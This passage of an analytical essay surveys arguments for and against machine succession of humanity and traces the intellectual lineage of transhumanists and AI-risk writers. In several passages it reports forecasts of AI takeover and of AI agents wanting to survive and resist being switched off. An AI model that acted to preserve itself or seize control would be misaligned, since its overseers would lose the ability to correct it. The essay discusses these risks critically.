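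The symmetry can make extreme human control look reasonable. Carlsmith points to Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", in which somebody uses AI to stop everyone else from building a machine that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the advanced computer chips, though he says he doesn't advocate it. Anyone able to do that could do much more. Alexander argued in an earlier essay that only a "Gardener" over the whole universe could save human values from endless competition. Carlsmith shares the worry about AI but thinks people who hold this picture should also distrust themselves.

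They can reply that most people would accept power if it were free and harmed no one, but do not try to seize it. Good people limit how they pursue their aims, and societies have developed rights, elections and checks on power for those who don't. A machine with no such limits would differ from us in more than its final goals. Carlsmith accepts this distinction and considers the claim that all capable AIs will seek power in bad ways one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk. His criticism adds a condition to premise 2, that the successors must also inherit our restraint towards those who are weaker if they are to carry on what we value.

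Carlsmith was harsher about the few enthusiasts who trust whatever wins. They don't need machines to carry on anything, because they regard strength as proof of worth. He asked whether they would still think so if the winners put people in prison camps, or if the winner were a cloud of tiny self-copying machines that eats your mother. Winning doesn't make something good. He added that people who only want to be on the winning side should consider backing empty space, since physics will eventually end every civilisation.

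### Consent and killing

Even worthy successors could replace us in a way that wrongs us. Alexander asked readers to imagine a fleet of aliens coming to kill humanity and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He was confident that almost everyone would still fight them, and that almost no one would call the Native Americans racist for objecting when colonists killed them. He argued that the rights to life, liberty and property come before any ranking of who has the better future.

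Alexander also wrote that if the aliens want to kill us, "then they're not as superior to us as they think". This confuses the worth of the successors with the wrong they do. Many people today live well in countries that their ancestors took by force. Their lives have full value, but the conquest was still a crime. Similarly, a civilisation of machines could be wonderful for those living in it even if it had murdered everyone who came before, and their happiness would have value without excusing the killing.

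Moravec's forecast fails this test in its last stage, when the machines take the Earth without the consent of the people on it. The young Yudkowsky accepted that superintelligences might use people for their atoms. Shiller's proposal does better, because he ruled out force and mass suicide and would let anyone who wants children have them. Humanity would shrink over several generations, and the last humans would have the company of their artificial descendants.

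But if nobody may force people to stop having children, and some people keep having them, humanity does not die out. Shiller's thesis then becomes advice to would-be parents, most of whom would probably ignore it. People might also stop having children because machines had made life too expensive, as Moravec expected in a free market, but it would be odd to call that consent.

Consent also separates two kinds of humanist. If everyone alive freely chose to be the last generation and felt no loss, humanists who objected only to the harm done to living people would have no complaint left, but those who reject premise 3 would still think that something irreplaceable was gone.

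Hanson proposed a way to protect people without settling what machines should want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that what matters most in the long run is a law that everyone can accept and that keeps the peace and allows trade. Under such a law, we should tolerate capable, law-abiding robots with all sorts of values, much as we tolerate neighbours we disagree with. A commenter answered that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. The blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objected that machines that wanted us to do well would be far better than machines that merely kept their contracts, just as we would gain far more from a world economy that wanted above all to please us than we can by trading with it.

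Law could work without anyone agreeing on what a good future is, but it protects the weak only while somebody is able and willing to enforce it. Hanson thought many competing successors would be more likely than a single AI to respect human property, so his proposal depends on his forecast that no single machine will pull far ahead. Moravec designed the same kind of protection for his robot companies, and he did not expect it to last.

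### The right heirs at the right time

Between the two camps is the view that machine succession would be acceptable, perhaps even splendid, but only with the right heirs and at the right time. Alexander takes this position. He describes two extreme futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that we couldn't follow, and remember us fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between by default, and whether he would call it a catastrophe depends on a few features:

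- Consciousness matters most. If it disappeared from the universe, he thinks the loss might be total.
- He would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of one model might be closer to a hive mind than a nation.
- Art, philosophy and curiosity should continue. Any machine will study physics if that helps with its goal, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and an AI built for one purpose might have none.

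He adds that the machines should not take over by force. Alexander doesn't expect such successors to appear unless people work to make them, and he thinks the same work would let us trust them with decisions about the future.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for this view because it doesn't require the heirs to be human. Yudkowsky and Soares also want superintelligence one day but object to building it now. Christiano gave the clearest reason for waiting. Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people could then think for longer and still hand over control later. They could not take control back from a successor that turned out badly. He considered building a good successor a plausible "Plan B" if alignment proved too difficult.

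Waiting has downsides, as Bostrom's calculation about people now dying of old age shows, and Hanson could add that human values will drift while we deliberate. But losing the whole future because the first attempt went wrong would be far worse, unless we count only people now alive, as Bostrom did in that calculation.

We could have artificial descendants without giving way to them. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that making them could give our own lives more meaning, partly through a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die. Parents get this from children without dying to make room for them, and Danaher's reason for creating artificial offspring would hold even if humans stayed in charge. His proposal offers much of what attracted Moravec and Minsky to the idea, though it would not satisfy Shiller, who wanted resources to go where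 they do the most good.

It is harder to know when the right heirs have arrived. Alexander's most important condition is consciousness, and there is no agreed test for it in a machine. Shiller called it "a very reasonable stance" to say that we can never know whether we have created artificial minds. If that is true, anyone who insisted on being sure that the heirs were conscious would in practice refuse succession as firmly as Weizenbaum did.

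## Who welcomes machine successors today, and who has changed sides?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in March 2025, is the most distinguished person who now welcomes machine successors. Larry Page, Guillaume Verdon and Daniel Faggella hold versions of the same view, and nobody has a reliable count of the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, have grown more afraid of machine successors since 2023. Before then, they thought machine succession was a long way off and had not campaigned for it.

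### Richard Sutton

Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Creating Human-level AI*, slides from about early 2015, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He also extended a steady trend to predict that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

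Sutton certainly drew on Moravec's work, since he showed how fast computing power was growing with a figure that he credited to Moravec and dated to 1998. He may also have echoed Moravec when, according to press reports, he said that AIs "could displace us from existence". The headline of Moravec's 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University reproduces, used a similar phrase about robots, "displace us as the dominant form of life". This evidence is weaker, because editors usually write headlines and the resemblance alone doesn't show that Sutton was quoting anyone.

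The 2015 talk ended with what Sutton called the enslavement problem. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery is wrong and fails in the long run, so people who make superintelligent slaves will have "super-intelligent adversaries". He advised them to share power with AIs, starting by losing their "sense of entitlement". He said laws, politics and culture would have to change to make this work, and "conventional humans" would inevitably become less important.

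AI risk writers could accept the warning about adversaries, which is close to Wiener's point about the clever Greek slave. But Sutton's definition covers only machines that work against their will, and Moravec had already argued that engineers could build robots to enjoy serving. Such robots would not be adversaries, though someone might still find it distasteful to create them.

By 2023 he was speaking openly of succession. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he challenged the prevailing view of alignment in a talk that year and suggested that giving advanced AI autonomy might be desirable, even necessary. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, quoted him as saying that enhanced humans and then AIs would succeed us, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

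In 2025 he set out his reasoning in four steps for Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

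Sutton concluded that either AIs or humans augmented by AI would succeed us. The fourth step of his argument, which links intelligence to power, is the least secure. The cleverest people don't usually hold the most power, and Sutton remarked that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The step is more convincing as a claim about species, since humans dominate the other apes. Patel accepted all four steps and wanted to know which kind of succession we would get.

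Sutton gave two reasons to think positively about machine succession. The first was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success for that project. The second was from "the point of view of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Plants, animals and humans are all replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now people are beginning to design minds, and those minds will design others. He thought we should be proud of starting this stage.

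We probably would not understand these minds any better than we understand our children. Developers can't explain in detail how today's language models work. Sutton's own advice, in the 2015 slides, was to design only general principles and algorithms and let computation and data determine the rest. A mind made that way may deserve the name "offspring", but its makers would be handing the world to something they did not understand.

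Sutton said that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or to be horrified. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that people who think the present is good tend to distrust change, and that he thought the present was "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were offering.

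Patel then suggested treating AIs as sensible parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this had never stopped parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton partly accepted this, and added that any change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". It is hard to see how succession could be voluntary if Sutton's four steps are right, because it would happen even to people who refuse it, though they might still choose whether to augment themselves.

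Earlier in the interview, Sutton described a danger that Yudkowsky would recognise. An AI could send out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorb what they had found, but that information might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would take over its mind. He expected digital minds to treat this as a serious security problem. Yet he called it "kind of aggressive" for people to insist that the future develop as they want, because they want different things and would end up fighting. That is a fair worry about people who want to dictate every detail of the future, but much less so about people who only want to stay alive.

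Sutton was blunter with David A. Price, who wrote about the "cheerful apocalyptics" of AI for *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. Landymore gives the main quotations in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton said there was nothing sacred about humans, and that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He also asked whether a parent would want a button to turn their child off for doing the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but people can call the police if a grown child becomes violent, and there might be no comparable authority to call about a superintelligence.

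Sutton also told a conference in September 2025 that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The future of AI*, the abstract of another talk, he compared the politics of AI with the politics of people and advised avoiding centralised control in both. Some people may well profit from the fear, but that isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

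### Page, Verdon and Faggella

Google co-founder Larry Page's reputation as a successionist rests on other people's accounts. In his book *Life 3.0*, MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of his own species. Sigal Samuel retold the quarrel in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Musk and Tegmark have both warned about the dangers of AI, so we know Page's view mainly from people who did not share it.

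Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He described it as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, which people can help along by developing AI as fast as possible. He wrote that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he doesn't mind whether minds run on cells or chips. The young Yudkowsky also wanted the fastest route to superintelligence, but he trusted the machine to find out what was right, whereas Verdon trusts the process that produces it. Carlsmith's objection to people who back whatever wins applies to Verdon, because a universe could drift towards something terrible.

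Samuel listed powerful admirers of e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are good signs that e/acc is fashionable among investors, but they don't show that the three men want machine successors. Altman's post was a boast about speed, and an investor can want AI to develop quickly without wanting it to replace people.

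Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done more than the others to organise the successionists. He hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, and interviewed Sutton for it. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he presented that episode as part of a "Worthy Successor" series. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium, also called "Worthy Successor", at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel could attend only if she agreed not to name anyone but the keynote speakers.

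Faggella told his audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. AI might carry the flame much further and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine. People could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes", he said, or they could ask "the cosmic questions". (Human cells have 23 pairs, but his argument doesn't depend on the number.)

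The comparison assumes that AI can carry the flame. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander observed that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing like them, and that minds built by deep learning may not need them. If such minds are not conscious, spreading them across the galaxy would not spread experience. Even if they are conscious, one torch can light another without going out, so Faggella's argument is a reason to create conscious machines if we can, but not a reason for humans to disappear.

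Some of his guests wanted less than he did. Samuel met transhumanists who hoped to preserve a version of humanity through life extension, enhancement and uploading. A biologist wanted to ask AI how best to merge people with machines, then let it direct its own evolution and therefore ours, although only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in the AIs because they were trained on human writing.

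Sutton's forecast undermines that researcher's consolation. He expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human data, and to be much more powerful as a result. His example is AlphaZero, which he told Patel was an improvement on its predecessor, AlphaGo, because it used no human knowledge and learned only from experience. This works well for a game, because the rules determine who has won. But a successor to humanity that learned everything this way might pick up very little of the human spirit.

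Hanson defends AI descendants on evolutionary grounds. In Quillette he compared them with descendants who might settle in space. Once people live both on Earth and in space, each group may have reason to favour its own. Until then, he argued, evolution gives nobody a general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant. He made an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. But if biological humans will compete badly with AI, as Hanson's opponents fear, the equivalent exception for AI covers nearly everyone who has children.

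### How many people hold this view?

Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that few people hold successionist views, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He also described a feeling among AI researchers that anyone who favours people over AI has caught a "mind virus". Samuel was more alarmed, writing that successionism was "not a fringe view". She reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, as did staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy.

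Not everyone at the symposium welcomed machine successors. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress and one of the speakers, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella evidently thought his own side was a small minority.

No good count of successionists exists. The only percentage in circulation comes from a reader who commented on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog. The reader mentioned "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who think it acceptable for AI to supplant us, but cited no survey. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something equally bad. A scientist who answers 10% might be horrified by that chance or might not mind it.

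A count would also depend on the question asked. Sutton, the biologist and the AI company's researcher would all probably agree that something other than present-day humans should inherit the future. Alexander might too, if the heirs were conscious and did not take over by force. Far fewer people would accept the death of everyone now alive. A survey would need separate questions about uploading, a slow handover to conscious machines, and extinction. Even then, it might miss people who privately agree with Faggella but don't want their names in the newspaper. Sutton, Verdon and Faggella state their views openly, although Landymore's headline describes AI leaders as "secretly hoping" for our end.

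### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. That week he spoke at an MIT Technology Review event, transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He had concluded that digital minds might be a better kind of intelligence than ours. Many copies of one model can learn from different data and then combine the changes directly, whereas people have to share what they know slowly, in words. Sutton was interested in the same ability when he talked about copies that go out to learn and report back.

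Hinton's estimate of the timing changed too. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He thought the threat to human survival was closer, and nothing suggests that he began to care more about it in 2023.

Hinton's forecast now sounds almost exactly like the successionists'. In a lecture in Toronto in October 2023, he said of the machines, "My guess is that they will take over", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He added, as Moravec might have, that humanity was probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. He also said that he hoped he was wrong.

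In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said he expected trouble from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because they will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). This is a short version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

The next month Hinton proposed giving AIs something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This reverses Moravec's family metaphor, making the machines the parents and humans their dependent children. Hinton's version more realistically shows who would hold power. But maternal instincts evolved over millions of years, and engineers don't know how to build a lasting equivalent into a machine.

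Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and came to think that five to twenty years was plausible. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That October he, Hinton and others published a position paper warning that nobody knew how to make AI behave reliably in line with complex values, but LeCun was not persuaded.

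In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that understands the world without pursuing goals of its own. If this works, the AI would have no goal to defend and so no reason to resist being switched off. It also could not be the successor Faggella wants, which would have experiences and purposes richer than ours.

Hinton and Bengio became afraid when they decided that superintelligence might arrive soon, whereas Yudkowsky changed sides by giving up the belief that it would automatically be good.

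### People who were never asked

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who writes about the risks of AI, has long asked his colleagues, "What if you succeed?" In slides published by the Future of Life Institute, he remarked that nobody had suggested reducing the planet to a cinder was better than preserving human civilisation. But the computer scientist Edward Fredkin and Moravec had suggested that our survival might matter less once we had created higher minds. Russell was pointing out that some people who foresee the end of humanity don't regard it as a disaster, which makes it harder to rely on them to prevent it.

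Samuel objected that successionists talk about value as if someone measured it from outside the universe. She argued that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since the universe has no point of view. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too. Her argument therefore shows only that our interests still count even if theirs are larger, and leaves open how to weigh the two.

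She did not want to preserve humans exactly as they are. Pope Leo had recently written in an encyclical of a duty to "remain profoundly human", but she thought this was not enough of a guide because humans have always changed. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for example. She wanted a humanism that would help people decide which changes to accept.

Landymore accused the successionists of contradicting themselves by treating humanity as expendable while also giving it the cosmic role of producing what comes next. These views are consistent, because humanity could be essential to producing its successors and unnecessary afterwards. The problem with their view is that people's lives matter to them whether or not those lives lead to something greater.

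The most serious charge against successionists is that they are making a decision for everyone else. Samuel thought the average person would find their answers repugnant, and noted that some technologists who embraced successionism also want to escape the control of democratic governments by founding colonies in space or self-governing "network states". Verdon's investors include Balaji Srinivasan, a leading advocate of such states. We can infer little about Verdon's beliefs from an investor's politics, but those politics make it harder to assume that these companies would put the decision to a vote.

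The commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared a successionist to someone who hopes to replace all Chinese people with robots. Hardly anyone would find it strange to shun that person, the commenter wrote, so a plan to replace everybody shouldn't be respectable either. The comparison is unfair to Sutton, who says that change should be voluntary, and to anyone who imagines a peaceful handover over many generations. It fits the researcher who was cheerful about nobody surviving. The commenter called such people "entitled", which is also Sutton's criticism of people who want humans to stay in charge.

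Sutton answers that most people have never controlled the future. He is right that ordinary citizens have no say over nuclear weapons, but few of them think they should have none, and this is no reason to exclude them from a larger decision. The first step of his argument, that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, also makes consent very difficult. If that is true, nobody can agree to succession on humanity's behalf, and a single company could impose succession on everyone by building the machine first.

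## Do the two camps form one lineage or two?

The two camps' forecast of superhuman machines comes from one lineage, but the fear that such machines will have the wrong goals also has an older source. Yudkowsky and Bostrom learned to expect superhuman machines among transhumanists who read Moravec, and they argued, published and raised money in the same places. Wiener, Good and Minsky had all written about machines with dangerous goals before those transhumanists started their mailing list. But they founded no school, so it is hard to trace their influence on the people who turned AI risk into a field.

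Similar ideas do not prove descent, because people often think of the same thing separately. Five tests give firmer evidence:

1. Borrowed forecasts and calculations: one writer uses another's figures and credits them.
2. Personal contact: the writers met, corresponded or argued in the same forum.
3. Shared institutions: they relied on the same journals, organisations or donors.
4. Shared premises: they started from the same assumptions, including some that many outsiders reject.
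5. Descent of the conclusion: one writer took the verdict itself, whether welcome or fear, from another.

Archives and accounts can settle whether the two camps shared people, meetings and money. Shared premises are weaker evidence of a single lineage, because two people can pick up the same premise from the culture around them. The strongest evidence would be that one camp's conclusion descended from the other's, since the conclusion is what they disagree about.

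### Borrowed figures

Bostrom took the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power from Moravec, in a paper he dated 1997 and revised in October 1998. A journal received Moravec's own paper on the subject in December 1997, so both were working on the estimate at about the same time. Vinge had already used Moravec's *Mind Children* for the growth of hardware, and Sutton later showed one of Moravec's figures in his slides.

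The influence on Yudkowsky was less direct. At 11 he read *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular book about Moravec and other scientists with extravagant plans. He then encountered the idea of the Singularity in Vinge's writing.

Bostrom could use Moravec's estimate without sharing his hopes, so this test shows little more than that the forecast has a common source.

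### The mailing list, the journal and the institute

The Extropians were transhumanists who believed in perpetual progress and in people remaking themselves through technology. Their mailing list opened in 1991, and Robin Hanson joined at the start. Bostrom joined in 1995, and Yudkowsky was arguing there as a teenager in the mid-1990s.

Max More, who led the Extropians, wrote in a comment on Roots of Progress that most of current transhumanism "grew from the extropians" and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part. More has a stake in the movement's importance, and the same comment credits Extropians with creating Bitcoin, although nobody has firmly identified its inventor. But Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled *AI Risk & Opportunity*, similarly wrote that members of the Extropians' mailing list had hundreds of discussions containing ideas that Bostrom,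 Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Outsiders can't check who first raised a particular worry, because subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private and the public archive begins in 1996.

People on the list often disagreed. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, and 13 did. Yudkowsky thought More's comments underestimated how different an AI would be from humans, which prompted him to start drafting his own AI design. He was still debating AI with the Extropians in January 2026, when he met online with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

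Moravec's 1998 paper estimating the brain's computing power opened the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. On 23 March Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, told the Extropians that the issue was out, copied Moravec's abstract and invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded that year with the philosopher David Pearce. The message shows that he promoted the paper but not that he chose it, since he did not call himself the journal's editor. On the same day Hanson was questioning Moravec in the commentary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies keeps with the paper. The journal's second issue included Hanson's own article on whether a singularity was near. In 2002 the same small journal, renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which made "existential risk" a standard term.

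The Foresight Institute, which Minsky advised, connects him to the AI risk camp. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation, and the Singularity Institute opened that July. Yudkowsky and Minsky had their public exchange at another Foresight meeting a few months later.

These early backers were supporting a plan to build a superintelligence. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the institute later turned from creating advanced AI to making it safe, though exactly when is unclear. Yudkowsky had already come to fear such a machine by the time the investor Peter Thiel gave $100,000 in February 2006. The institute thus moved from one camp to the other under the same founder.

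| Person | Link to the transhumanists | Link to the AI risk writers |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Published in the first issue of their journal | Supplied one of Bostrom's estimates |
| Marvin Minsky | Advised the Foresight Institute | Gave Yudkowsky the Riemann example |
| Eric Drexler | Promoted nanotechnology, which the Extropians often discussed | Endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Christine Peterson | Worked for the Foresight Institute | Advised the Singularity Institute from 2004 |
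| Anders Sandberg | Wrote for the journal and the Extropians list | Worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Peter Thiel | Took part in the early online discussions | Donated to the Singularity Institute |
| Nick Bostrom | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Advised the Singularity Institute from 2004 and directed his own institute from 2005 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Posted to the Extropians list | Co-founded the Singularity Institute |

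Peterson's row is a reason not to read too much into such links. She asked Yudkowsky to come away from the microphone in 2000, and four years later she was advising his institute. Moravec's links are the weakest in the table, and the AI risk writers knew him mainly as an author.

### Shared premises

Both camps think that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of. The World Transhumanist Association took this view in its 1998 founding declaration, which supported "the well-being of all sentience", including artificial intellects. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), 70% of the association's members later said in a survey that they favoured human rights for robots that think and feel like humans "and aren't a threat to human beings". Moravec would have accepted rights for such robots and seen little need to require that they pose no threat. Yudkowsky also supports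 such rights, but he has spent most of his career on the threat that machines might pose.

This premise passes the test because many people reject it. Weizenbaum did, and so do most religious traditions that give humans a special status. People are less likely to share an unusual belief by chance, so this is some evidence of a shared origin, and the mailing list and the association could have spread the belief. But Minsky and Moravec held it before either existed, as did Quillian when he spoke to *Life* in 1970. It was common among AI researchers who thought of the brain as a computer, so Yudkowsky and Bostrom could have learned it from the field's literature.

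### One bundle, according to Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres have made the best-known case for a single lineage. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective Altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls these ideologies "a single entity extended across time" and argues that each grew out of earlier ones. Torres took part in the movement for about a decade before turning against it.

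The argument explains two opposed groups. Accelerationists want to build superhuman AI quickly because they expect it to bring abundance, immortality and the settlement of space. People whom Torres calls doomers want to stop because they think a badly made AI would destroy that same future. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent dangerous AI, he wanted enough survivors to keep a chance of "reaching the stars someday". Torres takes this as a sign that Yudkowsky and the accelerationists are defending the same utopia. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarising Torres's work on effective accelerationism, describes that movement's vision of the future and Effective Altruism's as "more or less identical".

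Gebru and Torres also count the twentieth-century eugenics movement as an ancestor. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk includes a passage about intellectually talented people having fewer children than others. He had also sent the Extropians a racist email about intelligence. He later apologised for it, but Torres says he never withdrew the claim it made.

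Gebru and Torres are largely right about contact, institutions and premises, and the table above supports them. Their definition of membership is much weaker. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList", but also describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism. A single belief, that machines will soon take people beyond human limits, can therefore link someone to two or three of the ideologies and meet the definition. It would be better evidence if the same people usually held two separate beliefs, such as one about ethics and one about technology.

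Gebru is just as loose in her treatment of Yoshua Bengio. According to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), she wrote in May 2023 that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about rogue AI and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Those citations show that Bengio borrowed an argument, not that he wants to upload his mind or settle the galaxy.

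Moravec and Minsky also came too early to belong to the movement. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, puts its start in the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and in Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century philosophy whose followers hoped to conquer death and spread life through space. Moravec was already writing about intelligent machines in 1978, and Minsky's main warning dates from 1984. They were ancestors of the bundle, so the thesis explains the quarrel between Yudkowsky and the accelerationists better than it explains the quarrel this history began with.

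The eugenics connection is relevant to transhumanism and to Bostrom personally. Neither Wiener's bottle factory nor Good's scheming machine came from eugenics, so it cannot be the source of the fear of wrong goals.

The thesis still has followers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness and AI, uses it to explain whom the AI safety movement intends to save. The paper describes the movement as a community with shared methods and overlapping funding, and objects that companies write their safety frameworks internally, without public deliberation. That objection deserves an answer whatever the movement's ancestry.

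### Replies to the thesis

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts much of this, agreeing that Yudkowsky and the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen share several assumptions despite their disagreements: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech, and we would explain this by calling the system liberal democracy.

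But Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres partly answer this by saying that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that their claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build superhuman AI. Globaia includes this answer in its simplified version of their table. Their claim is more careful than the one in Torres's journalism, and the evidence for it is better.

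Brennan also thinks Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about facts, because anyone who believed AI might kill everyone within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This is true of many people who joined the worried side after 2022. But factual beliefs can't fully explain who worries, because Moravec and the young Yudkowsky both thought machines might end the human race and were not alarmed.

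James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered in an essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They want a left-wing futurism and think the acronym gets in its way. Hughes directs the institute that publishes the old transhumanist journal, so he is defending his own side. The accusation of conspiracy theorizing also misses Torres's main claim. People can share a mailing list without a secret plan, and Torres compares the movement's growth to suburban sprawl, which usually happens without one.

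*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the critics' talk of secular religion and end times repeats Christian and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. A commenter made the simpler point that overlapping membership does not make several movements one coherent thing. The commenter's point is better, because embarrassing ancestors don't refute Torres's argument any more than they refute Yudkowsky's.

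### The case for two lineages

Muehlhauser's timeline is the best evidence that the fear has roots outside transhumanism. Of its 13 dated entries up to 1993, five are about the mathematicians von Neumann, Turing and Good, including three about Good alone. Four begin with works of fiction. The other four are about Butler, Moravec, Vinge and Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that an ultraintelligent machine might "render the human race redundant". Minsky's 1984 warning appears only as a cross-reference beside *With Folded Hands*.

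Some of these people influenced one another, since Turing and Wiener both cited Butler and Good had worked with Turing. By 1987 even Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who criticised AI, accepted that machines able to improve themselves could bring "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". They all reached these ideas without the Extropians.

But this older line has a gap. In 1970 Good proposed an association to discuss the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but nobody founded the association. The nearest equivalents were the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s and the Singularity Institute in 2000, both of which came out of transhumanism. Good had readers, including Vinge, but he had no students working on the problem and no organisation to continue his work.

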